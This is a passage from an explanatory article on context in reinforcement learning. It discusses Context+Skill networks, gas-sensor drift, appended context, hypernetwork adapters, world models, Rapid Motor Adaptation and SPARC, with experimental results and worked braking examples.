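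The tests were even less familiar than this small share suggests, because training varied only one setting at a time. It therefore covered only four lines that cross in the middle of the region. The networks never trained on a combination such as gravity 15% below normal and drag 15% above, although both values are within the trained limits. The test combinations were also evenly spaced, and only two of the ten values of each setting fell within ±20%, so all four settings were within the trained range in only 2⁴, or 16, of the 10,000 combinations.

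In Flappy Ball and Lunar Lander, the full network did much better than both ablations on both goals. The two ablations performed about equally, except that the skill-only network landed the spacecraft faster than the memory-only one. In Flappy Ball, the results of the six evolution runs largely overlapped, so the advantage was not due to one lucky run. When Tutum and Miikkulainen changed the settings two at a time over the wide range, the full network passed 21 pipes on average, hardly fewer than the 22 it had needed to complete training.

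The driving results were weaker. The full network kept closer to the lane centre than the skill-only network and finished nearer the target, with about equally smooth steering. It steered much more smoothly than the memory-only network and finished slightly nearer the target, but kept to its lane about equally well or slightly worse. Tutum and colleagues rate the full and memory-only networks about equal in safety overall.

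### Twenty-one pipes without a collision

One Flappy Ball trial, in which all three networks were tested on the same 21 pipes, shows what the full network could do. The forward flap was 75% stronger than normal, while the upward flap, gravity and drag were all at 58% of their normal strength. At that gravity, a ball takes about 31% longer to fall a given distance from rest, and with less drag, a moving ball loses speed more slowly.

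| Network | Pipes passed | Pipes hit |
|---|---|---|
| Full Context+Skill | 21 | 0 |
| Skill-only | 16 | 5 |
| Memory-only | 15 | 6 |

Both ablations made a similar mistake at the fourth pipe: they flapped upward and forward, rose too high and too fast, and could not come down in time for the gap in the fifth. The full network held back from flapping early enough for the weak gravity and drag to lower and slow it. It never flapped upward without also flapping forward during the test, which makes sense when an unnecessary rise takes so long to undo.

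The researchers picked this combination, one of 10,000, to explain how the networks differ. It does not show how often the full network avoided every pipe. For Lunar Lander and CARLA, they present histograms of the difference between two networks' scores. These can show that one network did better than another, but not how often the better one still failed.

### Does a signal that barely changes represent the context?

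To find out how the full network handled this test, Tutum and colleagues compared its modules' outputs with their outputs under normal physics. They reduced each module's outputs to two components with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The table gives the mean squared differences in these components between the two conditions.

| Network | Module | First component | Second component |
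|---|---|---|---|
| Full Context+Skill | Context | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Full Context+Skill | Skill | 0.007 | 0.018 |
| Memory-only | Context | 0.139 | 0.061 |
| Skill-only | Skill | 0.414 | 0.088 |

The Context module's output hardly changed when the physics changed, which the researchers acknowledge is the reverse of what one might expect. If the module adjusts the agent's behaviour to new physics, its output ought to change a lot. On the first component, the output of the same kind of module in the memory-only network changed about 35 times as much in squared terms, so the typical change was about six times as large.

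Tutum and colleagues call this effect standardization. In their account, the ablations' modules responded to the new conditions with new outputs, which their Controllers had never learned to handle. The full network's modules had learned to keep their outputs within the familiar range, so its Controller could still choose the right actions. They compare this with Miikkulainen's earlier sentence-processing system, where the context was standardized by design, whereas in Context+Skill standardization emerged through evolution without being specified.

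The Controller can get information about gravity from the Context module only if the module's output differs between weak and normal gravity, which raises a problem for this otherwise attractive account.

Even a small difference in the signal could change the Controller's action, because the Controller multiplies its inputs by weights, which can be large. The information could also lie in the eight dimensions that the analysis left out. Principal component analysis keeps whatever varies most, and in a fast game that may be the ball's position from moment to moment. It could therefore miss a smaller, steady difference caused by gravity that still affects the action.

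The structure of the Skill module suggests another explanation. This module has no memory and no input from the Context module, so it cannot adjust its output to suit the physics. Its output can stay the same in two conditions only if it receives similar observations in both or does not respond to the differences. The simplest explanation is that the full network flew a similar course in both conditions, whereas the ablations flew too high and crashed, so their modules received unusual observations and produced unusual outputs.

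If so, the steady outputs were at least partly a result of good flying rather than its cause. A driver who brakes early enough on ice reaches the stop line as gently as on a dry road, so someone who watched only the last few metres could not tell which road it was. The difference is in when the driver started to brake. In Flappy Ball, it would be in the brief moments when the network did not flap.

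Another possibility is that the full network hardly identified the physics. Evolution may have found a cautious way of flying that works under many conditions. If the network also avoids the plain upward flap in normal gravity, its success in weak gravity may come more from this way of flying than from any estimate of the context.

Two further experiments could distinguish these explanations. Researchers could train a small separate network to predict gravity from the Context module's output, much as OpenAI tested whether its robot hand's memory contained the size of the cube. They could also copy the memory that the module built up in weak gravity into an agent playing in normal gravity and see whether the agent flaps less. If it does, the signal both contains the context and affects the agent's actions.

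Context+Skill therefore has an explicit context representation in its architecture, but the published analysis gives much weaker evidence that the Context module's signal represents the context.

### What the comparisons leave open

The full network outperformed each of its parts used alone in two games, and size alone does not explain this. Tutum and colleagues evolved a skill-only network with as many weights as the full one, and it generalized worse than the smaller skill-only network, apparently because it overfitted the training conditions.

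They made no similar check for the memory-only network. Its Controller receives the current observation only after it has passed through the LSTM, while the full network's Controller also receives it more directly, through the Skill module. A memory-only network with a larger memory, or with the observation fed directly to its Controller, might have closed part of the gap. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from separating context and skill.

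More importantly, the researchers did not compare Context+Skill with a network trained on more variation, the approach it was meant to improve on. They could have evolved the memory-only network on settings that varied by 75% and all at once, which in a simulator only requires changing a few numbers. Keeping the wide range for the tests was a fair way to measure extrapolation, but it doesn't show whether a memory-only network trained on that range would have matched the full network or fallen well short. An engineer whose simulator can produce the harsher conditions therefore can't tell from these results which approach to choose.

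Skill-only networks also generally trained on fewer conditions than the other networks. Each generation used newly drawn settings, and evolution stopped when a network reached the target score. Skill-only networks generally did so in the fewest generations. This could explain some of their weakness, though probably not all of it.

In CARLA, each type of network evolved only once because the simulator was slow. The 1,225 tests measure how those particular networks drive, but they do not show whether a second evolution would produce the same ranking. The driving agents received only five distances to the edges of the lane, with no speed reading. Only a network with memory can estimate its speed from how quickly those distances change. This ability, which has little to do with recognising an unfamiliar car, may be why the memory-only network drove better than the skill-only one.

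Memory may have given the full network another advantage over the skill-only one. In training, the Context module kept its memory between episodes of the same task. The researchers tested each combination of settings in Flappy Ball and Lunar Lander three times, with different pipes each time in Flappy Ball, and averaged the results. If the module also kept its memory between these attempts, the network began the second and third with experience of the new physics. That is a legitimate use of memory, but readers can learn little from a three-attempt average about the first attempt, which matters most for safety.

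None of the tests changed the physics in the middle of an episode. Li tried something similar in poker, with an opponent that switched among the four simple strategies every 50 hands. After about 300 hands, ASHE 2.0 had settled on a style of play that worked well against the mixture, rather than following each switch, and it won far more than Slumbot did. This compromise works well in poker, where a player can lose some hands and still win overall, but a similar one would be unsafe for a car on ice.

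The tasks were also small. The agents received between five and eight accurate numbers at each step, and the tests changed the physics only in ways that training had already included in a milder form. Gravity, for example, varied during training and could be weaker still in the tests. The experiments did not change any condition that had been constant throughout training, for example by adding a sudden side wind.

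### Gas sensors that change with age

Miikkulainen's group also tried a context network on measurements from real equipment. Industrial gas detectors often use cheap metal-oxide sensors, which change slightly and permanently each time they contact a gas. The accumulated change, called sensor drift, makes a program trained to recognise gases with new sensors less accurate as the sensors age. A technician can recalibrate the system with fresh samples of known gases, but this is expensive and requires carefully controlled conditions.

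Warner, Devaraj and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Using context to make gas classifiers robust to sensor drift*, treated the age and condition of the sensors as context. They used a public data set from the University of California San Diego. According to *Assessing Machine Learning Approaches to Address IoT Sensor Drift* (2021), it contains 13,910 measurements of six gases by 16 sensors over 36 months. The measurements are split into ten chronological batches, and each measurement consists of 128 numbers. Warner and colleagues left out toluene because three batches contained no samples of it.

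Like Context+Skill, their network has a skill layer for the current measurement, a recurrent network for context, and a layer that combines the two. The recurrent network reads one labelled sample of each gas from every earlier batch, in chronological order, and summarises the sequence in ten numbers. The researchers trained their network by gradient descent instead of evolution, and used a simpler recurrent network because an LSTM did not significantly improve performance.

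For each batch from the third to the tenth, the network was trained on all the earlier batches and tested on the new one. This was repeated 30 times, and the network was compared with three alternatives. The first was the same feedforward network without the context part, trained on all the earlier batches. The other two were ensembles, in which a separate classifier learned from each earlier batch and the classifiers voted, with more weight given to those that had done best on the most recent labelled batch. One ensemble used neural networks, and the other used support vector machines, an older type of classifier that had held the best published results on these data.

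| Model | Average accuracy, batches 3–10 | Accuracy on batch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network with context | 88.2% | 76.3% |
| Feedforward network alone | 86.9% | 73.7% |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 84.0% | 69.3% |
| Ensemble of support vector machines | 76.4% | 55.1% |

Context reduced the average error rate from 13.1% to 11.8%, which removed about one error in ten. Most of the improvement over the older method came from training a single neural network on all the data, with or without context. But the benefit of context was statistically significant, and a feedforward network with about as many weights as the context model did no better than a smaller feedforward network. Context helped significantly in batches 7, 9 and 10, where the network had a longer history, and made results slightly but significantly worse in batch 6. In the last batch, even the best model misidentified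 almost one sample in four.

This comparison is fairer than those in the games in one important respect, because the networks with and without context trained on the same batches and so were exposed to the same variation. A separate context signal still helped, but only by 1.3 percentage points. The effect may differ in size for agents, whose mistakes can compound.

The agent in Flappy Ball can get its context by observing how the ball responds to the current physics. Warner and colleagues' network receives no labelled samples from the batch it has to classify, so its context is instead a forecast of the sensors' condition based on their past. This forecast can fail if the sensors suddenly start to change in a new way.

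The method is limited in practice because it needs new labelled samples of every gas to keep its history up to date, and users would like to avoid the work of obtaining them. Warner and colleagues suggest extending the design to unlabelled samples, but they expect consistent patterns to be harder to learn from these. They also expect context to help most where conditions recur, as temperature and humidity do. Sensor wear is permanent, so it offers less of this repetition.

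## Does it help to tell an agent its context directly?

The Context+Skill networks had to infer the strength of gravity from the movement of a ball. In many tasks, engineers could supply such a value instead. A delivery robot can weigh its load, and hospital records include a patient's age and weight. An agent given the correct values does not have to experiment to find them, and supplying them often helps. In several experiments, however, agents did worse with the correct values than without them.

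### Adding the values to the observation

The simplest method is to append the context to the observation, so that the car in the braking example receives friction as a third number alongside speed and distance. Engineers then train the network as usual.

*Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) proved that a contextual Markov decision process is certain to have an optimal policy only if the policy can depend on the context. A single policy can serve two contexts if the same action is best in both, in every state they share. If the best actions differ in any shared state, as in the exclusive-or example, a context-oblivious policy must choose wrongly there in one of the contexts. The proof concerns the best possible policy, which training may not find.

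Researchers built CARL, a library of simulated tasks with adjustable contexts, and compared agents that received the context with agents that did not. In one task, a two-legged robot had to walk while the viscosity of its surroundings varied between 1 and 2.5 times the normal value. Agents that received the viscosity learned faster, performed better by the end of training, and failed much less often in tests. In another task, agents had to swing up a pendulum of varying length. The two kinds of agent did about equally well on average. Those that received the length did better in some new contexts, but those without it did far better in others.

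A third experiment measured results inside and beyond the training range separately. The agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart while the pole's length and the time between decisions varied. When training covered a full rectangle of combinations, both kinds of agent did fairly well inside it and coped with fairly large areas outside it, though the agents with context reached further. When pole length and gravity varied instead, the agents without context did much better. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the two effects cancel out. A long pole in strong gravity does fall about as fast as a short pole in weak gravity, so an agent may not need to know either value. Neither kind of agent dealt reliably with new combinations or with values beyond the training range.

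The first of these pole experiments is harder to interpret because the researchers report appending pole length and gravity, although the experiment varied pole length and the time between decisions. If that report is correct, the agents with context were given gravity, which never changed, but not the time between decisions, which did.

### Opposite results on the same robot

Ndir and colleagues ran a similar comparison on four CARL tasks. The table gives the total reward agents collected throughout training, so it covers only contexts inside the training range.

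| Task | What varied | Context hidden | Context appended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Time between decisions | 287,170 | 283,847 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | Length | −115,649 | −80,745 |
| Driving up a steep hill | Engine power | 1,722 | 1,104,599 |
| Walking on four legs | Mass of the body | 57,552 | −20,673 |

The gain on the hill was so huge because engine power ranged from −5 to 5, and a negative value reverses the effect of every action. Without the sign, an agent cannot predict which way the car will go when it accelerates.

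Surprisingly, agents controlling the four-legged robot Ant did much worse when they received its mass, both in training and in tests on new masses. But Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, using the same type of robot and learning algorithm. They trained agents on masses of 5, 35 and 75 and tested them on masses from 0.5 to 100. Only the agents given the context could walk well with both light and heavy bodies.

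The difference may lie in how the two groups prepared and trained their networks. Beukman and colleagues divided each mass by the largest one in training, so no training value exceeded 1. If Ndir and colleagues supplied the raw masses, which ran from 25 to 75, these values would have been much larger than most of the robot's joint angles. Ndir and colleagues also used the same training settings for every method and trained for only 30,000 steps. Biedenkapp warns that appending context can require very different settings. The poor result on Ant may therefore come from bad training rather than from the context itself. Bad training may also explain a racing experiment, described in the next section, in which a policy with the true context did worse than one without it.

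### Letting the context change the network's weights

In many tasks, the agent should multiply the observation by a factor that depends on the context. For the insulin patients described earlier, the right dose is (G − 6)/k, where G is the patient's glucose and k is how much one unit of insulin lowers it. For every mmol/L above the target of 6, a typical patient (k = 2) needs half a unit and a sensitive one (k = 4) needs a quarter.

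The first layer of a network with appended context adds its weighted inputs, computing W₁s + W₂c + b, where s is the observation, c is the context, and W₁, W₂ and b are learned weights. Later layers can imitate multiplication, but they learn to do so only for the values in training. A hypernetwork allows more direct multiplication because it uses the context to produce the weights of a second network, which chooses the actions. In the insulin example, the hypernetwork could learn to output 0.5 for the typical patient and 0.25 for the sensitive one, and the second network would multiply G − 6 by that number.

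Beukman and colleagues call their version the Decision Adapter. The main network first turns the observation into 256 numbers, x. The hypernetwork H turns the context into weights θ for a small additional network, the adapter A. The adapter processes x, and the system adds the result to x before the final layer chooses the action:

θ = H(c)

x ← x + A(x; θ)

All the parts train together by ordinary reinforcement learning. In the comparisons, every type of network had about the same number of adjustable weights.

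The first test used a simple system in which each action a moves a point by an amount proportional to c·a, where c is the context, and the agent has to keep the point near zero. The researchers trained agents with c at −5, −1, 1 and 5 and tested them with values from −10 to 10. Agents that weren't given the context failed, because a negative c reverses the effect of every action. But when the researchers used only positive values, these agents did almost as well as those given the context. Even within one task, whether an agent needs its context depends on how much the right actions differ between contexts.

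A harder version had two context values and 16 training combinations, with no value above 5 in magnitude. The adapter and the network with appended context both did well inside the training range. When the first value was between 8 and 10 in magnitude, the adapter earned 50 to 150 points more than the network with appended context, out of a maximum of 200. The difference was smaller just outside the training range. Two other designs, which gave the context a more limited effect on the network, earned almost perfect rewards in the training contexts but did poorly elsewhere, so tests in the training contexts alone would not have distinguished them from the adapter.

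Context made less difference to the final result in the pole-balancing task. Agents trained without context on pole lengths of 1, 4 and 6 eventually generalized to lengths from 0.1 to 10 about as well as the others. But those without context needed more than 600,000 training steps to reach an average reward of 400 out of 500, while the adapter and the network with appended context needed fewer than 100,000.

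### Context inside a learned world model

Some agents learn a model of their world and practise inside it. Dreamer, a well-known example, compresses observations into an internal state, predicts how each action will change that state, and trains its policy on imagined sequences of events. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (Prasanna, Farid and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways to give Dreamer the context.

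If engineers append the context to the observation, it enters the model only when a real observation arrives. The model then has to carry the value along in its internal state through every imagined step. In the researchers' own design, the context enters the prediction at each step:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, c)

Here h is the model's memory, z is the part of its internal state that it samples at random, and a is the action. The policy and the parts that predict images and rewards also receive c directly.

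The researchers tested both designs, and a Dreamer without context, on balancing a pole and on the two-legged walker. They varied gravity and pole length in the pole task, and gravity and the strength of the robot's joints in the walker task. Each agent trained on 100 contexts and observed either accurate numbers or camera images. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 1 matches an agent trained specifically for a similar context.

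Inside the training range, all three versions scored at least 0.95, so context could add little. The next table gives the scores when both factors were beyond the training range.

| Task and observations | Context hidden | Context appended | Context in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, numbers | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Pole, images | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Walker, numbers | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
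| Walker, images | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Placing the context in the world model worked best on average across all the experiments, including those where only one factor varied. But for the walker with numerical observations, the version without context scored highest. When only joint strength varied, the order reversed, with scores of 0.57 without context, 0.60 with appended context and 0.67 with context in the world model. When agents balanced a pole from images, the best version scored only a third as much as a specialist.

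Prasanna and colleagues also compared the images that the models produced. Given a pole longer than any in training, the model with built-in context tried to draw one longer than it had ever encountered, while the model with appended context drew the longest pole from its training. When the researchers supplied a false length, the image from the model with built-in context followed it more closely. They take this as a good sign because it suggests that the model keeps context separate from everything else. It could also be unsafe, because such an agent may act on a faulty sensor reading even when its camera shows that the reading is wrong.

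### Calculating what would happen in a nearby context

The methods so far need training in several contexts. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* proposes a method that can start with training in one, if engineers know how the context appears in the task's equations.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate Q(s,a,c), the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s under context c and then follows its policy. For a task without randomness, the Bellman equation connects this value with the value one step later:

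Q(s,a,c) = R_c + γQ(s′,a′,c), with s′ = f_c(s,a)

R_c is the immediate reward, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The function f_c gives the next state. The context-enhanced Bellman equation replaces f_c and R_c with straight-line approximations around the training context c₀:

f_c ≈ f_c₀ + (c − c₀) · ∂f/∂c

R_c ≈ R_c₀ + (c − c₀) · (∂R/∂c + ∂R/∂s′ · ∂f/∂c)

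The derivatives are evaluated at c₀. The last term is needed because the reward may depend on the next state, which changes with the context. The program shifts the next state and reward of a step the agent recorded in the training context by these amounts, then trains the agent as if the step had happened in the nearby context.

Suppose a car at 20 m/s brakes as hard as it can for half a second. Its new speed is 20 − 0.5μg, with μ for friction and g for gravity as before. On dry road, with friction of 0.8, the car slows to 16.08 m/s. The derivative of the new speed with respect to friction is −4.905, so for ice, with friction of 0.2, the method predicts

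16.08 + (0.2 − 0.8) × (−4.905) = 19.02 m/s

This is exactly right, because the speed after one step varies linearly with friction. The policy that extended a straight line from dry road to ice went wrong because total stopping distance doesn't vary linearly with friction. Here the straight line covers only half a second at a time, and an agent that practises many such steps can learn the correct stopping distance for ice without driving on it.

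The method fails if the car brakes gently. Suppose the commanded deceleration is 3 m/s². Dry road allows up to 7.8 m/s², so a small change in friction doesn't affect the stopping distance, and the derivative is zero. The method therefore predicts that the car will brake just as well on ice and stop in 67 m. But ice allows only about 1.96 m/s², so the car skids and needs 102 m. The relationship has a kink at the point where the tyres lose their grip, which the derivative on dry road can't reveal.

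For smooth relationships, the researchers proved that the error in Q is at most proportional to (c − c₀)², so a context twice as far from c₀ can have four times the error. The proof also requires a sufficiently low discount factor, and how low depends on the system and the policy. In a task like braking, the common value of 0.99 would meet this condition only if the policy hardly reacted to the car's speed. Experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem of how useful the method is.

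The experiments compared the method with ordinary training in one context and with domain randomization, which collected real experience in nearby contexts. On a pendulum task with varying gravity and goals, the method and domain randomization both consistently beat ordinary training, and the calculated samples sometimes worked much better than the real ones. When a simulated running robot had to reach a target speed, both did well for targets up to 2, but ordinary training gave the best results above 2.6. In this task and another with a walking robot, the context was a goal, so the method had to adjust only the rewards. Those results provide little evidence about changes in physical conditions such as friction.

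### Why the right numbers can still mislead

Like the straight-line braking policy, a network can respond badly to a context value it never received in training. Beukman and colleagues showed this in the pole-balancing task by varying the pole's mass, which an agent without context could largely ignore. They scaled the mass in two ways before giving it to the network. With one scale, test values were up to about 100 times larger than the training value. The network with appended context then failed to generalize at all, and the adapter did worse than an agent without context. With the other scale, the appended-context network and the adapter both did much better on the same poles, so the unfamiliar input values had caused the failures.

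Irrelevant values can cause the same problem. In another experiment, the researchers added inputs that had no effect on the pole and were always 1 in training but 0 in testing. Networks with appended context got much worse as the number of these inputs grew. The adapter was far more robust, performing better with 100 useless inputs than the appended network did with 20. Useless inputs generally did less harm when they behaved the same way in training and testing. This kind of failure could occur if an agent trained at one hospital were used at another that fills in an unimportant field of its records differently.

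Measured values are also imperfect, and the harm from an error depends on the context. Suppose a friction sensor reads 0.1 too high. On a road with friction of 0.7, a car that relies on the reading brakes less than 4 m too late. On ice, it brakes 34 m too late, because it needs 102 m to stop instead of the calculated 68 m. When Beukman and colleagues added random errors to the context in tests, both the adapter and the appended network performed worse. The adapter still outperformed the agent without context until the errors were very large, with a standard deviation equal to 3 m of pole length. That is encouraging, but balancing a pole may tolerate larger errors than stopping on ice.

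The hardest case is a decisive factor missing from the list. Suppose the car receives the correct friction, 0.8, and starts braking 25.5 m from the obstacle, but it is pulling an unbraked trailer that weighs half as much as the car. The trailer increases the stopping distance to about 38 m, so the car hits the obstacle at about 11.5 m/s (42 km/h). A context-oblivious car that always starts braking at 40 m would have stopped in time. Braking that early is unnecessary on most dry roads, but the spare distance also protects the car against conditions its designers never considered. An agent that uses its context to remove such margins depends on the list being complete.

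### Batteries, rules and other kinds of context

The experiments above treat context as a set of physical quantities that stay fixed during an episode. Biedenkapp proposes a broader view in a 2026 paper that sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. He separates context that the environment imposes (allogenic), such as gravity, terrain and the length of a robot's limbs, from context that the agent's own behaviour produces (autogenic), such as battery charge, worn parts and the current subtask.

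The two kinds also tend to change at different speeds. Terrain changes abruptly when a robot steps from a path onto grass, whereas a battery runs down gradually. Biedenkapp therefore suggests that agents may need different learning mechanisms for each.

The distinction could matter for a car driving down a mountain, whose brakes weaken as they heat up. An agent that treats brake strength as something the environment imposes can only brake earlier as the brakes fade, but one that has learned that its own braking causes the heat can choose a low gear at the top. However, in the ordinary model of a decision problem, the state already includes things that the agent's actions change, so engineers could add brake temperature to the observation. A separate category is worth having only if agents learn better with it, and that still needs testing.

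Biedenkapp also wants context to include team roles, limited resources, and rules and regulations. His example is a self-driving car that leaves Germany, where the Autobahn has no general speed limit, and must obey a limit as soon as it crosses the border. Rules are a particularly good case for telling an agent its context directly, because a car cannot work out a speed limit from its own motion the way it can estimate friction from how quickly it slows down.

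Giving an agent a rule as an input does not ensure that the agent follows it. A car trained with speed limits of 50, 80 and 120 km/h has to extrapolate when it enters a 30 km/h zone, and its network may handle the new number as badly as any other unfamiliar input. Engineers can cap the car's speed directly, though, because they know the correct response to a speed limit in advance, which is not the case for the right braking distance on an unfamiliar surface.

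## What if the agent must work out its context for itself?

A car can estimate road friction from how well its brakes work, even though it has no instrument to measure it directly. An agent that remembers its recent commands and what followed them can make the same kind of estimate, much as Context+Skill used the movement of a ball.

A network needs examples with the right answers to learn to infer the context from such a history. A simulator can supply them because its program sets the value of the friction. An agent can therefore train with the true context and then operate without it outside the simulator.

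### A walking robot that feels the ground

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) introduced Rapid Motor Adaptation, a widely copied version of this idea. The researchers used a 12 kg four-legged robot with no camera. They estimated its context from the difference between how its software commanded the joints to move and how they actually moved, which depends on such things as the load and the ground.

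Training has two phases, both in simulation. In the first, an expert policy learns to walk with full knowledge of its context c. This consists of 17 numbers for the load and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, friction and the height of the terrain. A context encoder, ψ, compresses them into eight:

z = ψ(c)

The expert chooses its action from the robot's state, its previous action and z. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so z needs to contain only what helps the robot walk.

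A real robot cannot supply c. In the second phase, a history network φ receives h, the states and actions of the last half second, and learns to produce the same eight numbers. Training minimises the squared error

‖φ(h) − ψ(c)‖²

On the real robot, φ(h) takes the place of z, and the policy no longer needs any context values.

If the history network learned only from walks guided by the true z, its training data would not include the stumbles that its own errors cause. The researchers therefore had the simulated robot walk using the network's estimates, which were poor at first, and trained the network to predict the true z from the resulting histories. Imitation learning uses the same remedy for compounding errors.

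When one history fits several contexts, the estimate that minimises expected squared error is the average of their codes, E[ψ(c)|h]. This matters for safety because the average may not describe any of those contexts. Suppose the code is a single number, 0 for dry road and 1 for ice, and both are equally common in training. With no informative history, the best estimate is 0.5, so the agent acts as if the road were halfway between dry and icy until its own movements reveal more.

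Kumar and colleagues tested their method in simulation with ranges slightly wider than those in training, changing the conditions about once a second.

| What the policy receives about its context | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Nothing (domain randomization) | 62.4% |
| Estimates of the physical values | 56.5% |
| Estimate of the eight-number code | 73.5% |
| True code | 76.2% |

The estimated code worked almost as well as the true one, but estimates of the physical values worked worse than no context at all. Exact physical values may be harder to infer and may include details that don't affect walking. A policy that received the history directly, without a separate code, walked poorly in simulation.

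The real robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of trials and came down steps on a hiking trail in 70%, although training had included no stairs. It also carried loads of up to 12 kg, twice the largest in training, with a high success rate. With the history network switched off, it rarely fell under heavy loads but hardly moved. Most indoor tests had only five trials, so the exact rates are uncertain.

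In one recorded crossing of the oily sheet, the robot began to slip before it had adapted. The estimated code then changed and stayed changed while the surface was slippery, and the robot recovered. The robot sometimes fell after a sudden drop on stairs or when rocks caught several of its legs.

The method has since spread to two-legged robots and to mechanical arms and hands, according to *DexFormer* (2026). DexFormer uses a single network that takes the history as input, with no separate module for the context, so researchers still disagree about whether such a module is necessary.

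### Training the expert and its replacement together

Training in two phases is awkward in practice because engineers have to decide when the expert is good enough, choose one saved version and freeze it. If they later improve the expert, they have to train the history network again.

Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, combined the phases. Their system, developed mainly at Sony AI, repeats these steps throughout training:

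1. The adapter policy, which receives observations and history but no context values, drives in the simulator and collects experience.
2. Reinforcement learning uses this experience to improve the expert policy and its context encoder ψ.
3. The history network φ takes a step towards the encoder's current output.
4. The program copies the expert's other parts into the adapter policy.

The history network's target now changes during training. The encoder might represent a heavy car as (1.0, 0.2) early in training and as (0.7, 0.6) later, although the car has not changed. The history network has to be repeatedly adjusted to match the new codes, and the policy that interprets the code changes as well.

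Grooten and colleagues suggest that this instability may help, because a history network trained to match one frozen encoder can overfit to that encoder's quirks, while a changing encoder exposes it to many good ones. They did not test this explanation separately. When they compared using the expert and the adapter to collect the experience, they found only small differences. Laps in unfamiliar cars were faster on two of three tracks when the adapter collected it.

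### A hundred unusual cars

The main tests used Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game with about 500 cars. The researchers ranked the cars by how unusual they were, based on features such as mass, size, weight distribution and engine type. They trained the agent on the most ordinary 80% and held out the other 20%, which included a tiny racing kart, an extremely fast concept car and a heavy pickup truck.

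Because the ranking combined many features, the tests mix extrapolation with new combinations of familiar values. The agents had already trained for each track, and every method used the same varied set of cars in training.

The table shows the share of held-out cars that finished a lap, averaged over three training runs. Grand Valley is a 5.1 km road circuit, the Nürburgring is a difficult 25.4 km road circuit, and Catalunya is a 1.1 km course on dirt and tarmac.

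| Policy | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 95.2% | 81.9% | 100% |
| Observation and history | 92.6% | 86.7% | 99.3% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 97.1% | 78.0% | 100% |
| SPARC | 98.1% | 89.0% | 100% |
| Observation and true context | 90.9% | 89.6% | 85.3% |

On Grand Valley, SPARC failed with about two cars in a hundred, compared with five for the policy that saw only current observations and nine for the policy given the true context. SPARC failed with only one car fewer than Rapid Motor Adaptation, which is within the margin of error.

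Inference did less well on the other tracks. On the Nürburgring, the policy with true context finished slightly more laps than SPARC, and Rapid Motor Adaptation did worse than the policy with only current observations. Rapid Motor Adaptation finished with only 88% of the cars it had trained on there, compared with 96% for that policy, so its problem on this track was at least partly poor training, not just unfamiliar cars. On Catalunya, the policy with only current observations finished with every car and was slightly faster than SPARC.

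The researchers scored speed by dividing each lap time by that of the game's built-in driver, so lower is better, and counted an unfinished lap as 2.0. On Grand Valley, SPARC averaged 1.049 and the policy with only current observations averaged 1.064. SPARC scored better here because it finished more often, not because it drove faster. Without the penalties for unfinished laps, the averages would be about 1.030 for SPARC and 1.016 for the simpler policy. That does not make the simpler policy better, because SPARC's average includes difficult cars in which the other policy could not complete a lap.

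Finishing is the more relevant measure for safety, though an incomplete one. The results do not include how often a car left the track or hit a barrier before finishing.

### More power, stronger wind and new physics

A second racing test used one standard car and varied its engine power and mass. Training covered 75% to 125% of the normal values, and testing covered 50% to 150%. The hardest cars were light and powerful, with up to three times the normal power-to-weight ratio, compared with at most about 1.7 times in training.

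SPARC finished in 99.9% of the tests outside the trained range, compared with 99.3% for the policy with true context, 99.2% for Rapid Motor Adaptation and 98.8% for the policy with only current observations. SPARC was also the fastest. All the methods did well, so most of the difference came from a few extreme settings.

The researchers also tested three simulated robots in winds up to twice as strong as in training. The table gives rewards in winds outside the trained range, averaged over five training runs.

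| Policy | Running robot | One-legged hopper | Two-legged walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 5,725 | 1,274 | 2,496 |
| Observation and history | 8,760 | 1,367 | 1,535 |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 9,034 | 1,308 | 2,306 |
| SPARC | 10,018 | 1,348 | 2,528 |
| Observation and true context | 7,821 | 1,710 | 2,325 |

Inference clearly helped the running robot. For the hopper, the true wind speed was much more useful than inference, raising the reward 27% above SPARC's. For the walker, SPARC scored 32 points more than the policy with only current observations, but the standard error of SPARC's result was 264, so that lead could easily be due to chance.

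In March 2025, an update to the game changed the physics of the cars, which provided a less artificial test. Grooten and colleagues took agents trained on the old version and ran them on the new one without further training. The next table gives the share of held-out cars that finished a lap of Grand Valley.

| Policy | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 93.2% | 74.8% |
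| Observation and history | 94.2% | 72.8% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 95.2% | 81.6% |
| SPARC | 98.1% | 97.1% |
| Observation and true context | 93.2% | 91.3% |

This is SPARC's most impressive result, because the researchers had not designed the change and did not know its details. But an ability to infer the new physics cannot explain the whole pattern of results. Rapid Motor Adaptation also infers its context from history, and it lost almost 14 percentage points. The policy with true context lost only two, although it had no history and its context values described the car, not the new physics. With familiar cars, that policy did best after the update, finishing with 99.8% of them, compared with 98.3% for SPARC. The percentages match whole numbers of cars, which suggests that the researchers tested only one trained agent of each type.

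### Why did true context do worse?

The policy with true context was the fastest on all three tracks with cars from training. It lost its advantage mainly with unfamiliar cars, perhaps because a kart's mass, though correct, was unlike the inputs its network was trained on.

An inferred context can avoid this problem because it reflects how the car actually behaves. In the earlier trailer example, a car that knew the true friction braked too late because the trailer had increased its stopping distance to 38 m. Suppose another car estimates friction from its own hard braking. With the trailer, it slows at 5.2 m/s² instead of 7.8, as it would without a trailer on a road with friction of 0.53. It would therefore estimate the friction as 0.53. This is lower than the true friction, but it accounts for the weaker braking, so the car would correctly start braking at 38 m.

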